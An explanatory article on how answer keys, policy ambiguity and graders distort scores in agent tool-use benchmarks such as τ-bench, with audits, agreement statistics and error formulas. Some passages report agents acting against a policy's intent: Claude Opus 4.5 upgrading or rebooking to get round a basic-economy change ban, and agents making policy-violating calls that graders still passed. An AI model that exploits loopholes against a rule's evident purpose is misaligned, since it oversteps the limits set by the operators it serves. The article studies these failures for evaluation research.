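These results reflect the state checks more than the judge. The models passed the state checks in 348 cases and the whole benchmark in 346, so the judge can have changed only two verdicts. At least 17 of the 19 errors must have come from overly strict state checks, which are also a problem in BFCL.

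The errors also affected the models unevenly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 66 tasks according to both the benchmark and the experts, while GPT-4o-mini passed 58 according to the benchmark and 64 according to the experts. The benchmark therefore exaggerated the gap between the models, putting it at 11 percentage points rather than the experts' three, even though its overall agreement rate with the experts was high.

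Vaghasiya and colleagues compared the 95.5% with the agreement rates of 69% to 90% that they had found in an audit of four existing benchmarks. They both designed the new benchmark and carried out the audit. The tasks and most of the models also differed, and they say that this is not a controlled comparison. A fairer test would have another team apply the method to tasks from the older benchmarks. That would be possible for BFCL and τ²-bench, which have simulators, but much harder for LiveMCPBench, where many tasks have no fixed state for a program to check.

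## How the evaluator's reading of a policy enters the key

Matching calls, comparing databases and asking a model judge all require someone to decide first what counts as correct. When a task comes from a policy, the annotators make that decision by interpreting the policy's wording. Another expert might interpret it differently, and a model whose calls fit that other interpretation will lose points.

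### Why a policy rarely fixes one sequence

Organisations usually write policies for employees who know how the place works and can ask a supervisor about an unclear case. A model under test has only the text. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, went through the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench clause by clause and found 17 points at which a competent agent could justify more than one action. Cao sorts such gaps into five kinds:

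- The policy does not cover the situation. The airline bans changes to basic economy flights, but its rules do not mention cancelling the ticket and booking another.
- The policy covers the subject but leaves out a particular case. Agents may compensate a customer for a delay after "changing or cancelling" the reservation, which leaves some doubt about a customer who keeps it.
- Two clear rules conflict. A shop might, for example, accept all returns within 30 days and refuse all returns of opened software.
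- A rule depends on something that the policy never defines.
- Each rule is clear, but the policy does not specify whether an agent may apply one after another. The airline lets basic economy customers change cabin, and it lets customers in other cabins change flights.

Real policies have the same gaps. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) draws on Amazon's public returns policy, which accepts items "in unused condition". People could reasonably disagree about whether trying on shoes counts as use. *DRIP-R* has 40 tasks built around ambiguities like this one, each with at least two defensible outcomes, such as a refund and a refusal.

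Security policies often don't specify how to meet their requirements, so two experts may agree completely about what a policy requires and still write keys with no function in common. In that case, an evaluator can accept both keys. If the experts disagree about what the policy requires, someone has to decide which of them is right, or whether the policy allows both answers.

A gap in a policy affects scores only if the functions let a model act on either reading. The shop in τ²-bench allows one change to the items in an order, and its policy does not specify whether a failed attempt counts. This makes no difference in practice, because a successful change gives the order a new status and the software then rejects any further change. The airline's software checks much less, and all seven tasks that Cao found affected were airline tasks. However, the airline's policy is also more complicated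 than the shop's, and Cao acknowledges that comparing two domains cannot separate these causes. The Windows API will let an administrator do almost anything, so gaps in a security policy are likely to affect scores.

### Slips and consistent readings

If an annotator believes that an upgraded ticket no longer counts as basic economy, that belief will affect every relevant key they write, unlike a random slip such as typing the wrong order number.

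Suppose one task in ten depends on this question, and two models are equally good at everything else. One allows the upgrade route and the other refuses it. If the annotator takes the strict view, the first model scores ten percentage points lower, whether there are 50 tasks or 5,000. A lenient annotator would reverse the ranking. A slip, such as a wrong order number in the key, instead fails any model that gives the right one. Over many tasks, slips lower the scores of similar models by similar amounts and mostly don't change the ranking. Adding tasks from the same annotator therefore makes the comparison less sensitive to slips, but not to the annotator's reading of the policy.

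An evaluator can tell slips and indecision from different readings of the policy by asking the annotator to redo some tasks a few weeks later without seeing the first answers. Differences between the two attempts are mostly slips or indecision. If the annotator's answers stay the same but differ from another expert's, the two experts probably read the policy differently.

Models also have habitual ways of reading a policy. Borkakoty and colleagues tested four models on their ambiguous returns and found that runs of the same model agreed with each other more than with runs of other models. A key written by one person will therefore tend to favour models that read the policy as that person does.

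### A score of zero in the Windows study

The zero that Llama-3-70b scored on the Windows task about running programs may reflect a difference in habits and not a mistake. Its calls and those in the key seem to serve the same two purposes:

| Apparent purpose | Answer key | Model without documentation |
|---|---|---|
| List the running programs | `NtQuerySystemInformation` | `CreateToolhelp32Snapshot`, `Process32First`, `Process32Next` |
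| Find their files | `GetLogicalDriveStrings`, `QueryDosDevice` | `OpenProcess`, `GetModuleFileNameEx` |

Microsoft's documentation supports the first row. According to *NtQuerySystemInformation function (winternl.h)*, that function can return an entry for each running process, including its image name. The sample code in *Taking a snapshot, viewing processes* lists running processes with the first four functions that the model chose. *GetModuleFileNameExW function (psapi.h)* documents the model's last function, which returns the full path of a process's program file.

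The key's other two functions, `GetLogicalDriveStrings` and `QueryDosDevice`, are used together in the sample in Microsoft's *Obtaining a File Name From a File Handle* to turn a device path into an ordinary one. Windows sometimes gives a file's location as a device path, which begins with the name of a device instead of a drive letter. In Microsoft's example, the path of a file on drive C begins `\Device\Harddisk0\Partition1`. `GetLogicalDriveStrings` lists the valid drives, according to Microsoft's *volume management functions*, and `QueryDosDevice` looks up what a drive letter stands for, according to its *QueryDosDeviceW function (fileapi.h)*.

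The key may be missing a step. The process entry that Microsoft documents has a field for the image name but none for a full device path, so the two drive functions may have nothing to translate. The annotators may have been thinking of an option of `NtQuerySystemInformation` that Microsoft's page does not list.

An expert could reasonably choose either route, because neither is clearly better. Microsoft warns that `NtQuerySystemInformation` may change or disappear and advises using other functions. But `OpenProcess` fails for some protected processes, and Microsoft recommends more reliable ways of finding a program's file than `GetModuleFileNameEx`.

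All this assumes the task was about running programs. The key contains no parameters, and `NtQuerySystemInformation` can also report the number of processors or the rules Windows enforces about which code may run. Since two of the three functions in the key concern drives, the task may instead have been about storage devices, in which case a list of running programs would be useless and zero would be a fair score. The model's answer is some evidence that the task was about programs, because the model had read the task's wording, but it may have misunderstood that wording.

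Fernández Saura and colleagues do not print the wording, so their paper doesn't show whether the zero was a false failure. They report that the search program had to retrieve 17 documents to find all three functions in the key. At least one of the three was therefore not among the closest matches to the task's wording, though similarity search is a crude guide to what a task requires.

The answer matters because there were only 14 tasks. If the researchers averaged over tasks, giving this one full marks would raise the model's average F1 without documentation by about seven percentage points and reduce the reported benefit of documentation from 37 points to about 30, which is still large. Publishing all 14 task descriptions would let other experts check the remaining ones.

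### Claude Opus 4.5 and the basic economy ticket

The airline case is easier to assess because the policy is public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes runs of τ²-bench in which simulated customers asked to change basic economy flights. The answer key required the model to refuse, but it sometimes upgraded the customer to a higher cabin and then changed the flights, with the option of downgrading the customer afterwards. In other runs it cancelled the ticket and booked a new one. One customer needed to travel on a different date after a death in the family.

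On a literal reading of the policy, the model did nothing wrong. Any customer may change cabin for the difference in price, and a customer who is no longer in basic economy may change flights. No rule forbids doing one after the other. thezvi defends the model on these grounds in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5*, arguing that a human agent who knew about the route would probably offer it and that an airline that objects should fix its rule. The original τ-bench paper also gives some support to indirect routes, because the agent in its airline example correctly offers to cancel a recently booked basic economy ticket and book a new one.

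The case for refusing rests on the rule's purpose. Basic economy tickets are cheap partly because they are inflexible, and a ban that anyone can avoid in two steps achieves very little. The policy's wording also offers some support. In the version Yao and colleagues published, customers can change cabin "without changing the flights", which suggests that the policy was meant to keep the two kinds of change separate. Another rule bars agents from providing procedures that did not come from the user or the tools. That arguably covers a workaround the model thought of itself, though probably not one the customer suggested.

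I think it matters whether the customer downgrades at the end. A customer who stays in the higher cabin has paid for a ticket that allows changes, so the airline has lost little. If they then move back down and get the difference refunded, they have changed a basic economy flight for free, which the rule was meant to prevent. A final-state check could distinguish these outcomes by cabin, but both counted as failures under the key.

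Anthropic then made the policy more explicit by stating that it was meant to prevent every path to a modification, and the model stopped using the workarounds. Anthropic gives no figures for this test, but the result suggests that the model could follow the strict rule once it was written down. Its failures on these tasks were therefore poor evidence that it couldn't follow rules. They did show how it behaves when a rule has a gap, which still matters to a company that wants its agents to respect a rule's purpose.

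Claude Opus 4.5 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.1% and 70.0% on the original airline tasks, and 87.8% and 77.4% on a version that Anthropic had corrected. The corrections also addressed other faults, so the loopholes explain only part of the change. Anthropic recommends against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

### How much the gaps affect scores

Cao tested three other models on the same 50 airline tasks, running each task four times per model:

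| Model | Seven affected tasks | Other 43 tasks | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% | 60.0% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% | 40.0% |

Leaving out the affected tasks would increase GPT-5's lead over Kimi-K2-Thinking from 12.5 to 16.2 percentage points. Of the models, GPT-5 most often tried to work around the gaps, and Kimi-K2-Thinking was the most likely to refuse to do so.

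The selection method probably exaggerates the difference between the two groups of tasks. Cao counted a task as affected only if at least one run had failed, so any task that every model always passed went into the comparison group.

Cao also argues that the affected tasks cannot simply be harder, because the strongest model lost the most on them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the strongest model loses the most on any task that nearly every model fails, whether the key is bad or the task is hard. On three of the seven tasks, the models succeeded in only two of 36 runs in total.

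Two of those three tasks involve compensation for a delay. The key gives the customer a certificate even though the reservation has not changed, and the models nearly always withheld it. In the original τ-bench policy, the offer is for a customer who complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel the reservation". Given that wording, the models' reading seems much stronger than the key's. Cao distinguishes a policy gap, where the key follows one of several defensible readings, from an annotation conflict, where no reading supports the key. I would put these two tasks close to annotation conflict.

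### Measuring agreement between experts

To measure directly how much a key depends on its author, two or more experts can write keys independently from the same policy and function descriptions, then calculate how closely the keys agree.

For a yes-or-no decision, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa. Suppose two experts read 40 requests from airline customers and decide whether the model should change the flight or refuse. These numbers are invented:

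| | Expert B: change | Expert B: refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: change | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Expert A: refuse | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

The experts agree on 18 + 12 = 30 requests, or 75%. But A chooses "change" 60% of the time and B 55% of the time, so if their choices were unrelated, they would both choose it in 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of cases. They would both refuse in 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. Chance agreement is therefore 51%, and

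kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49.

The experts achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The ten disagreements are also worth reading one by one. In six of them, one expert allowed the change and the other refused it, and in the remaining four the experts' positions were reversed. If A had allowed the change in all ten and B had refused, the likely explanation would be that they consistently read the policy differently.

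Raw agreement is especially misleading for long lists of functions. Suppose a second expert had written the five calls that earned the Windows model its zero. The two experts' keys would have nothing in common, and kappa would be almost exactly zero. But the experts would still agree on whether to include 2,629 of the 2,637 functions in the documentation, or 99.7%, because both left out nearly all of them.

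Krippendorff's alpha can compare the lists directly, and it also works with more than two experts or when some answers are missing. It needs a distance between any two lists. A simple choice is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of functions in both lists divided by the number in either. Identical lists have a distance of 0, and lists with nothing in common have a distance of 1. Alpha is then

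alpha = 1 − (average distance within tasks) / (average distance between all pairs of lists).

The two printed Windows tasks are enough to show the arithmetic, again with the model's answers standing in for a second expert's:

1. In the task about running programs, the two lists share nothing, so their distance is 1.
2. In the registry task, they share four functions out of six different ones, so their distance is 1 − 4/6 = 1/3.
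3. The average distance within tasks is (1 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.67.
4. The four lists make six pairs. The four pairs that combine lists from different tasks all have a distance of 1, so the average over all pairs is (1 + 1/3 + 4) / 6 = 0.89.
5. Alpha is 1 − 0.67 / 0.89 = 0.25.

Two tasks are far too few for a useful estimate, but the calculation is the same for 200. Jaccard distance ignores order and repetition, so an evaluator who cares about those could use edit distance instead.

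A low alpha shows only that the experts wrote different lists. To find out why, the evaluator can show each expert the other's key and ask whether it would also work. If both say yes, the benchmark should accept both answers. If either says no, there is either a mistake or a real disagreement about the policy.

The same keys provide a human baseline. The evaluator scores each expert's calls against the other's key, as if a model had written them. Swapping the two lists swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so each pair of experts has a single F1. If experts average an F1 of 70% against each other, a model that scores 72% agrees with the key about as well as another expert would. If the model later scored 85%, it might have become better at the task, or only better at imitating the expert who wrote the key.

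### Evidence from annotators

Borkakoty and colleagues had two annotators mark which outcomes were plausible for ten of their tasks involving ambiguous returns, and the annotators disagreed substantially. In a separate exercise, experts rated a sample of 30 conversations on several five-point scales. Their ratings matched exactly 23% of the time and were within one point of each other 72% of the time. Most of the kappa and alpha values were at or below what chance would produce.

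Two people picking at random from the five ratings would give the same rating 20% of the time and come within one point of each other 52% of the time, so the experts' exact agreement is very poor. Borkakoty and colleagues take this as confirmation that the tasks are ambiguous, which is plausible, but people also disagree when a rating scale is vague. Having the same experts rate some returns that the policy clearly covers would help to distinguish these explanations. If they agreed on those, the policy would be the likely cause of the disagreement.

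Research on other language tasks had already shown that datasets reflect their annotators' habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets of examples written by crowdworkers. Models did better when they were told which worker had written each example, and often did worse on examples by workers whose writing was not in the training data. The paper recommends using different annotators for training and test data. Its datasets did not involve tool calls, but a model could plausibly learn which functions an annotator prefers in the same way, for instance from worked examples in the prompt.

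In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank argued that disagreement between annotators often carries information and that researchers should stop treating it all as noise. Later benchmarks have taken this up, and Cao points to CondAmbigQA (2025) for ambiguous questions and Ambig-SWE (2026) for software requests with missing information. Cao's audit and DRIP-R apply the idea to policies.

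### What evaluators can do about it

The easiest remedy is to look for gaps before writing any keys. Cao asks whether each clause covers the situation, whether it deals with borderline cases, whether it combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on unstated assumptions. This was enough to find all 17 gaps from the text alone, with some help from AI tools. Five affected existing tasks, and the other 12 could cause trouble when someone adds new tasks.

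The policy's owners can then resolve some of the gaps. For a fictional airline, the owners are the benchmark's developers. For the Windows policies, an evaluator could ask MITRE, or a security team that has to apply them. Their answers should go into the policy that the model sees, because otherwise the benchmark tests whether the model can guess what the annotators were told.

τ³-bench shows what can happen otherwise. Its developers revised all seven tasks that Cao had identified but left the policy unchanged. In one task, the correct answer is now to upgrade the ticket and then change the flights, and in another it is to refuse. The simulated customers' instructions differ, so each answer may make sense on its own, but someone writing a new task still can't tell what the clause means. One sentence in the policy would have settled it. Evaluators should not remove every ambiguity, however,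 if they want to know how a model copes with the kind of policy that companies actually have.

Experts should also write their keys before they see any model output, since it is easy to approve a plausible answer after seeing it. A key written this way may miss valid routes, because models sometimes find ones that no expert thought of. The evaluator can keep the original key and add such routes later, provided that the reviewers do not know which model produced them and that the evaluator rescores every model against the new key.

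It also helps if the people who write the key have no stake in the result. In the Windows study, the researchers who built the system also wrote the key, so their reading of the policies influenced both the documents the models saw and the marks the models received. Anthropic corrected a benchmark, and its own new model then gained more on it than its older ones did. I see no sign of bad faith in either case, and Cao independently criticised some of the same airline tasks. But outside experts would have made both results easier to trust. A small project that can't afford them could at least have an outsider write keys for a random sample of tasks.

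When a policy really allows two answers, the key can accept both. In the airline case, it could accept either a refusal or an upgrade followed by a flight change. A model that refuses one customer and helps an identical one would then pass both times, though a company would probably object to the inconsistency. Evaluators could detect it by running each task several times and reporting how often the model changes its answer.

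Borkakoty and colleagues go further and replace the single correct outcome with ratings from model judges, which score how well the policy supports each decision, along with other qualities of the conversation. This avoids penalising a defensible answer, but the judges must now interpret the policy. On conversations set aside for testing, their ratings were within one point of the human ratings 84% of the time. They correctly identified which of seven outcomes a conversation had reached only 56% of the time.

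Evaluators can also report disputed tasks separately, as Cao recommends. For GPT-5, they would publish both its 64.5% on the undisputed airline tasks and its 60.0% on all of them, so readers could see how much the disputed keys affect the score. The evaluator should mark the disputed tasks before running any models. People look harder for faults in a task that a good model has failed, and removing only those tasks would raise the scores even if the policy were clear.

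## What audits of answer keys have found

Several teams have checked published answer keys, either by rereading the tasks or by having experts judge runs that a benchmark had already scored. τ-bench has received the most attention, and its auditors found faults in about half of the airline tasks.

### τ-bench Verified

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench by hand and published a corrected version, τ-bench Verified. They list 24 corrected keys for the 50 airline tasks and 18 for the 115 retail tasks. They also found that 31 airline instructions and 53 retail instructions left out something the simulated customer needed to know. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the key accepted only one of them.

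They estimate that these faults limited even a perfect agent to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They don't show the calculation, but their list of corrections supports the retail figure. Eight of the 18 retail corrections only allow independent changes to be made in a different order, or remove or replace a call that changes nothing. Those faults should not have lowered any model's score, because τ-bench compares final databases. The other ten affect which database counts as correct, and ten faulty tasks out of 115 would put the cap at about 91%. Two of the ten only add a second acceptable reason for cancelling an order, so the real cap was probably a little higher.

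The airline figure fits the scores of almost exactly 70% that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both got on the original tasks.

One of the corrected airline keys concerns a customer with a delayed flight who does not want to change or cancel the reservation:

| Version | Calls in the key |
|---|---|
| Original | `send_certificate`, for $150 |
| Corrected | `get_user_details`, `get_reservation_details` |

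The airline's policy allows a certificate for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. Under the original key, a model that followed this rule failed, and one that broke it by sending $150 passed. The corrected key no longer contains a call that changes the database, so an agent that does nothing can now pass the task.

Simple software could have caught some of the faults. In three retail tasks, the key included an exchange of an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. A program could detect this just by comparing the two item numbers.

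Some of the corrections are debatable. In one airline task, the customer says someone already approved a cancellation by phone. The correction changed the expected action from leaving the booking alone to cancelling it. If the booking does not otherwise qualify for cancellation, the airline might well want its agent to refuse, since the customer could be mistaken or lying.

Several other corrections delete a cancellation from the answer key on the grounds that the agent should first let the customer choose. Asking first is sensible, but the key describes the database at the end of the conversation, when the customer may already have chosen. An agent that asks and then cancels at the customer's request would fail the corrected key, unless the revised instructions prevent the customer from choosing.

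### Scores before and after the corrections

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on both versions and averaged three runs of each:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

GPT-5 came last on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. Someone using the original scores to choose a model for an airline would have picked Claude Sonnet 4 and might have ruled out GPT-5. The top two models also swapped places on the retail tasks, but the final gap between them, 0.9 points, is too small to mean much.

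The corrected keys probably do not account for the whole change. GPT-5 gained 33.6 points on the airline tasks, or nearly 17 tasks, but a 70% cap implies that faults blocked only about 15. Cuadron and colleagues also rewrote the customers' instructions. A customer who knows which card to use is less likely to pick the wrong one, which helps the model even where the key stays the same.

An evaluator could help separate the two effects by scoring the saved runs, made with the original instructions, against the corrected keys. Any rise in scores would come from the keys. New runs with the revised instructions would then show how much the instructions add.

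### Whether the auditors agree

The maintainers of HAL, Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks instead of repairing them. The reasons listed in *τ-bench (airline, clean)* include wrong passenger details, keys that contradict the policy, ambiguous descriptions, and requests that are impossible because their dates have passed.

Princeton publishes results for 13 agents on both sets. They average 44.4% accuracy in Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* and 62.0% on the 26 remaining tasks, so they must have averaged only about 25% on the tasks Princeton dropped. The gap between the best and worst agents also grew, from 37.5 to 51.0 percentage points. Not every agent's rank changed much, though. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* gives that model an accuracy of 51.6% on the original tasks, the fifth-highest, and it scored 67.7% on the smaller set, the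 sixth-highest.

A third audit, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Nine tasks were inconsistent with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The paper scored 13 agents by pass^5, which counts a task only if the agent passes it in all five attempts. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the agents' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the average agent passed almost none of the faulty tasks all five times.

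The similar totals of 24, 24 and 25 are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, partly because the audits are connected. Princeton lists the paper by Cuadron and colleagues among its sources, and the team behind the third audit overlaps with HAL's. Totals can also match when the tasks differ. Two auditors who each picked 24 of the 50 tasks at random would have 11 or 12 in common on average. Princeton's page gives no task numbers, and Cuadron and colleagues use their own numbering, so the published lists are hard to compare.

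Cuadron and colleagues considered 31 airline instructions underspecified, but Princeton dropped only 24 tasks. So at least seven of the 26 tasks that Princeton calls clean have instructions that Cuadron and colleagues found inadequate. Princeton's maintainers presumably disagreed because they tolerated more vagueness.

The two teams agree more about the kinds of fault. Both object to certificates that the policy does not allow and to keys that name the wrong passengers. Cao also flagged two tasks with certificates for delays, but treated them as gaps in the policy rather than mistakes in the key.

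Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, included more than 75 fixes in τ³-bench in March 2026. According to its repository, the fixes removed incorrect expected actions, clarified instructions, corrected impossible constraints and added missing fallback behaviour. In its announcement, Sierra credited outside audits, especially the one by Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon, and suggestions from users, including Anthropic.

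Sierra adopted the fixes, which is good evidence that many of the complaints were justified, because its researchers know what they meant each task to test. The total counts fixes rather than tasks, and it does not show how many proposed corrections Sierra rejected. Sierra's repository lists changes to airline, retail and banking tasks, while its announcement lists changes to airline, retail and telecom tasks.

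### An audit of four benchmarks

Rereading a key can reveal a fault that no model has ever run into. Vaghasiya and colleagues instead asked how often a benchmark's verdict on an actual run was wrong. Three experts read the complete records of 496 runs, one per task, and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. After the experts had settled their own differences, their verdicts conflicted with the benchmarks' in 92 cases, or 18.5%:

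| Benchmark | Model tested | Tasks | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, labelled retail | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL V4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

(MCP-Atlas uses a model judge to check whether an agent's final answer contains the expected claims.)

The causes depended on the scoring method. In BFCL and τ²-bench, the programs rejected harmless differences between states, required particular strings or relied on faulty keys. BFCL also ended some conversations before the model could correct an earlier mistake. In the two benchmarks with model judges, the judges sometimes applied inconsistent criteria, credited work that the agent had not done, or looked only at the final answer. Replacing exact checks with a model judge evidently does not eliminate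 scoring errors. LiveMCPBench's scores also varied widely when the researchers repeated the same run.

In one of the τ²-bench errors, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what any other upcoming flights had cost. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, so the model answered $708. It also made all five expected calls and left the database in the expected state. The run failed because the answer key required the string "1628" in the model's reply, a total that included the reservations the customer was cancelling.

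The researchers count this as a retail task although it is about flights, which leaves some doubt about which tasks made up the 112.

Cuadron and colleagues had also changed the key for a task involving one of these reservations, XEHM4B, for a different reason. They decided that the agent should have upgraded the reservation to business class before cancelling it, whereas the original key had economy. Their published list covers only calls, so it omits the $1,628. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe the calls in their version of the task as matching and criticise only the total. The task would count as faulty in both audits, but a developer who followed only one of them might leave the other fault in place.

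Readers cannot rank the benchmarks by quality from these error rates, because each benchmark's rate comes from a single model. A key that omits a valid route causes errors only when a model takes that route, and one model might never take it while another takes it every time. The τ²-bench figure also comes from a different model than the other three. In the researchers' own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, the number of wrong verdicts ranged from none to six out of 70 depending on the model.

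The paper is also slightly unclear about which tasks the experts reviewed. One part describes them examining "flagged" cases, and another describes a review of every task. The reported average of 10.8 minutes per task covers all 496 tasks, which supports the second description. The experts also found runs that had passed when they should have failed, so they cannot have looked only at failures.

### How wrong verdicts change a score

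False failures lower a score and false passes raise it. Let the false-failure rate be the share of successful runs that the benchmark marks wrong, and the false-pass rate the share of unsuccessful runs that it marks correct. Then

observed score = true score × (1 − false-failure rate) + (1 − true score) × false-pass rate.

Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-bench, eight were false failures and three were false passes. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not report how many of the 112 runs really succeeded, so suppose it was 90:

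1. The true score is 90/112 = 80.4%.
2. The false-failure rate is 8/90 = 8.9%.
3. The false-pass rate is 3/22 = 13.6%.
4. The observed score is 0.804 × 0.911 + 0.196 × 0.136 = 75.9%.

The benchmark therefore understates the score by 4.5 percentage points. That difference does not depend on the assumed 90 successes, because the errors remove eight passes and add three, and 5/112 is 4.5%. It also doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong, since six of the eleven errors cancelled out. A benchmark with 20 errors in each direction would give the right score while misjudging 40 runs.

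The formula also explains the 70% cap reported by Cuadron and colleagues. A perfect agent has a true score of 100%, so its observed score is 1 minus the false-failure rate, and a score of 70% corresponds to a false-failure rate of 30% for that agent. The do-nothing agent described by Zhu and colleagues passes 38% of the original airline tasks, only 32 points less than a perfect agent.

If the two rates are the same for every model, errors shrink the gaps between models but cannot change their order. With the rates in the example, each gap shrinks to 77.5% of its true size (1 − 0.089 − 0.136), so a ten-point lead would appear as 7.75 points. This is consistent with the wider spread that Princeton found on its cleaned-up tasks.

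GPT-5's move from last to first therefore needs another explanation. It may be due to chance, or the better instructions may have helped GPT-5 more than the other models. GPT-5 may also have had a higher false-failure rate, which would happen if it was better at following the policy in tasks where the original key violated it, as with the $150 certificate. Cuadron and colleagues do not break the scores down by task, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct.

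An evaluator can also use the formula in reverse to estimate a model's true score from its observed score, but should use error rates measured for that model. Applying Kimi-K2.6's rates to GPT-5 would mean assuming that both models encounter the same faults.

### What auditors miss when they review only failures

Failures are a natural place to start an audit, because a good model's failure is often a sign of a bad key. But an auditor who checks only the failures will find false failures and no false passes. In the example with 90 real successes, this auditor would add back the eight false failures but leave the three false passes in the score, and would report 83.0%, which is 2.7 points too high.

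Runs that match the answer key can still contain serious errors. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), who studied τ²-bench's airline tasks and found that between 8% and 17% of state-changing calls violated the policy even though the final state matched the key. Reviewing only failed runs would miss these violations.

An audit's findings also depend on which model's answers the auditor checks. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected 106 of 1,082 annotations in a set of questions about long documents. Zhang found the errors by reviewing questions that one system had answered confidently but been marked wrong on. This method is efficient, but it favours that system. If another system gives a different correct answer that the key also omits, nobody checks it. Zhang acknowledges that the overall error rate remains unmeasured and that only an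 audit of randomly chosen questions would establish it.

Corrections usually raise scores. All three models improved on both parts of τ-bench Verified, and the average rose when Princeton dropped tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work that uses tests instead of reference calls, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, and most of the agents it compared then scored higher. The reason may be that keys cause more false failures than false passes, as the τ²-bench counts suggest, but scores would also rise if auditors mostly looked for reasons why good models had failed.

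Reviewing every task avoids some of this bias. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of customer-service tasks with emotional customers, reports that its developers read all 580 tasks before release and corrected 101 of them (17%). They had also validated the reference sequences by running them, but a sequence can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, which may be why so many tasks needed correction. A human also made the tool calls on selected tasks that every model had failed, and completed them. This shows that those tasks were possible, but it cannot reveal tasks that are too easy to pass.

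Evaluators can measure how errors in an answer key affect rankings by correcting a sample of tasks and rerunning every model on it. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) uses this method in a neighbouring field, where models translate questions into database queries. The researchers corrected a sample of 100 tasks and tested all 16 open-source agents from a public leaderboard on the original and corrected versions. The sample does not depend on which tasks a particular agent failed, so the comparison does not favour that agent.

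### When a model looks for the errors

*Switchcraft* corrected ConFETTI's answer keys by having GPT-5 flag suspicious ones for a person to review. Two rounds of this changed 71 of the 506 keys, or 14%.

Many of the faults were plain mistakes. One customer asked for the balance of a savings account, but the key contained the number of the current account. Another wanted an appointment at 4:20 pm Eastern time, which the key listed as 09:20 UTC instead of 20:20. In 14 cases the key listed the wrong function. For example, one customer asked what an insurance policy covered, but the key listed the function for getting general information about the policy.

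The researchers also changed the wording of 86 conversations. In all but one, the customer's date had not been specific enough to determine the year or month in the key. For example, they changed a request to fly on "the 25th of December" to a request for 25 December 2023, so that the key's answer followed from the conversation. This is fairer to models that had guessed another year, but those tasks no longer test whether a model notices that the date is incomplete. Counting both kinds of change, the researchers modified 138 of the 506 entries, or 27%.

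A person saw only the entries that GPT-5 had flagged. The software marked all the others as reviewed, so any fault that GPT-5 overlooked stayed in the key. If GPT-5 caught four in every five faulty keys, for instance, about 18 would remain. The second round mainly covered entries that the reviewer had edited by hand and checked for consistency, so it would not necessarily find faults that the same model had missed.

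Models can miss whole categories of error. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* describes 11 τ²-bench runs in which two people confirmed that the agent had changed the database against the policy. A model judge passed ten or all 11 of them, depending on the set-up, and giving it the policy or the full conversation did not help. A stronger judge passed six without the policy document and none with it, but with the document it also failed most of the correct runs. Checking a key is a different task from judging a run, but both require the model to notice that a plausible call breaks a rule.

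The remaining faults may also favour models that resemble the one doing the checking. If GPT-5 misreads a conversation in the same way as the original annotator, it will not flag the key, and a model that shares the misreading will get credit for it. *Switchcraft* then tested eight models, six of them from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-5. The results show no obvious advantage for the OpenAI models. On the 52 ConFETTI tasks set aside for testing, Qwen-3.5-9B scored highest, at 48.1%, while the best OpenAI model scored 38.5%. The difference is only five tasks, so it does not rule out a small advantage for OpenAI models.

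On about a third of those 52 tasks, all eight models failed. Some of these tasks may be hard, but they would be a good place to look for false failures that GPT-5 missed. To estimate how many faults remain in the whole key, a person would have to check a random sample of the entries that GPT-5 passed. At the pace of Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts, checking 50 entries would take about nine hours.

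## What a small number of tasks can show

Even with a perfect answer key, a model's score on a few tasks can be far from its score on many more. The Windows security study had 14 tasks from six policies. Fernández Saura and colleagues report average F1 scores but no measure of uncertainty, so readers have to work out for themselves how much of a difference in scores could be luck.

### Seven successes out of 14

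Suppose an evaluator marks each of the 14 tasks pass or fail, and a model passes seven. The observed rate is 50%, but the evaluator usually wants to know the true rate, which is the share the model would pass among all tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen collection. This assumption suits the Windows study better than most studies, because the Windows study started from a random draw of policies.

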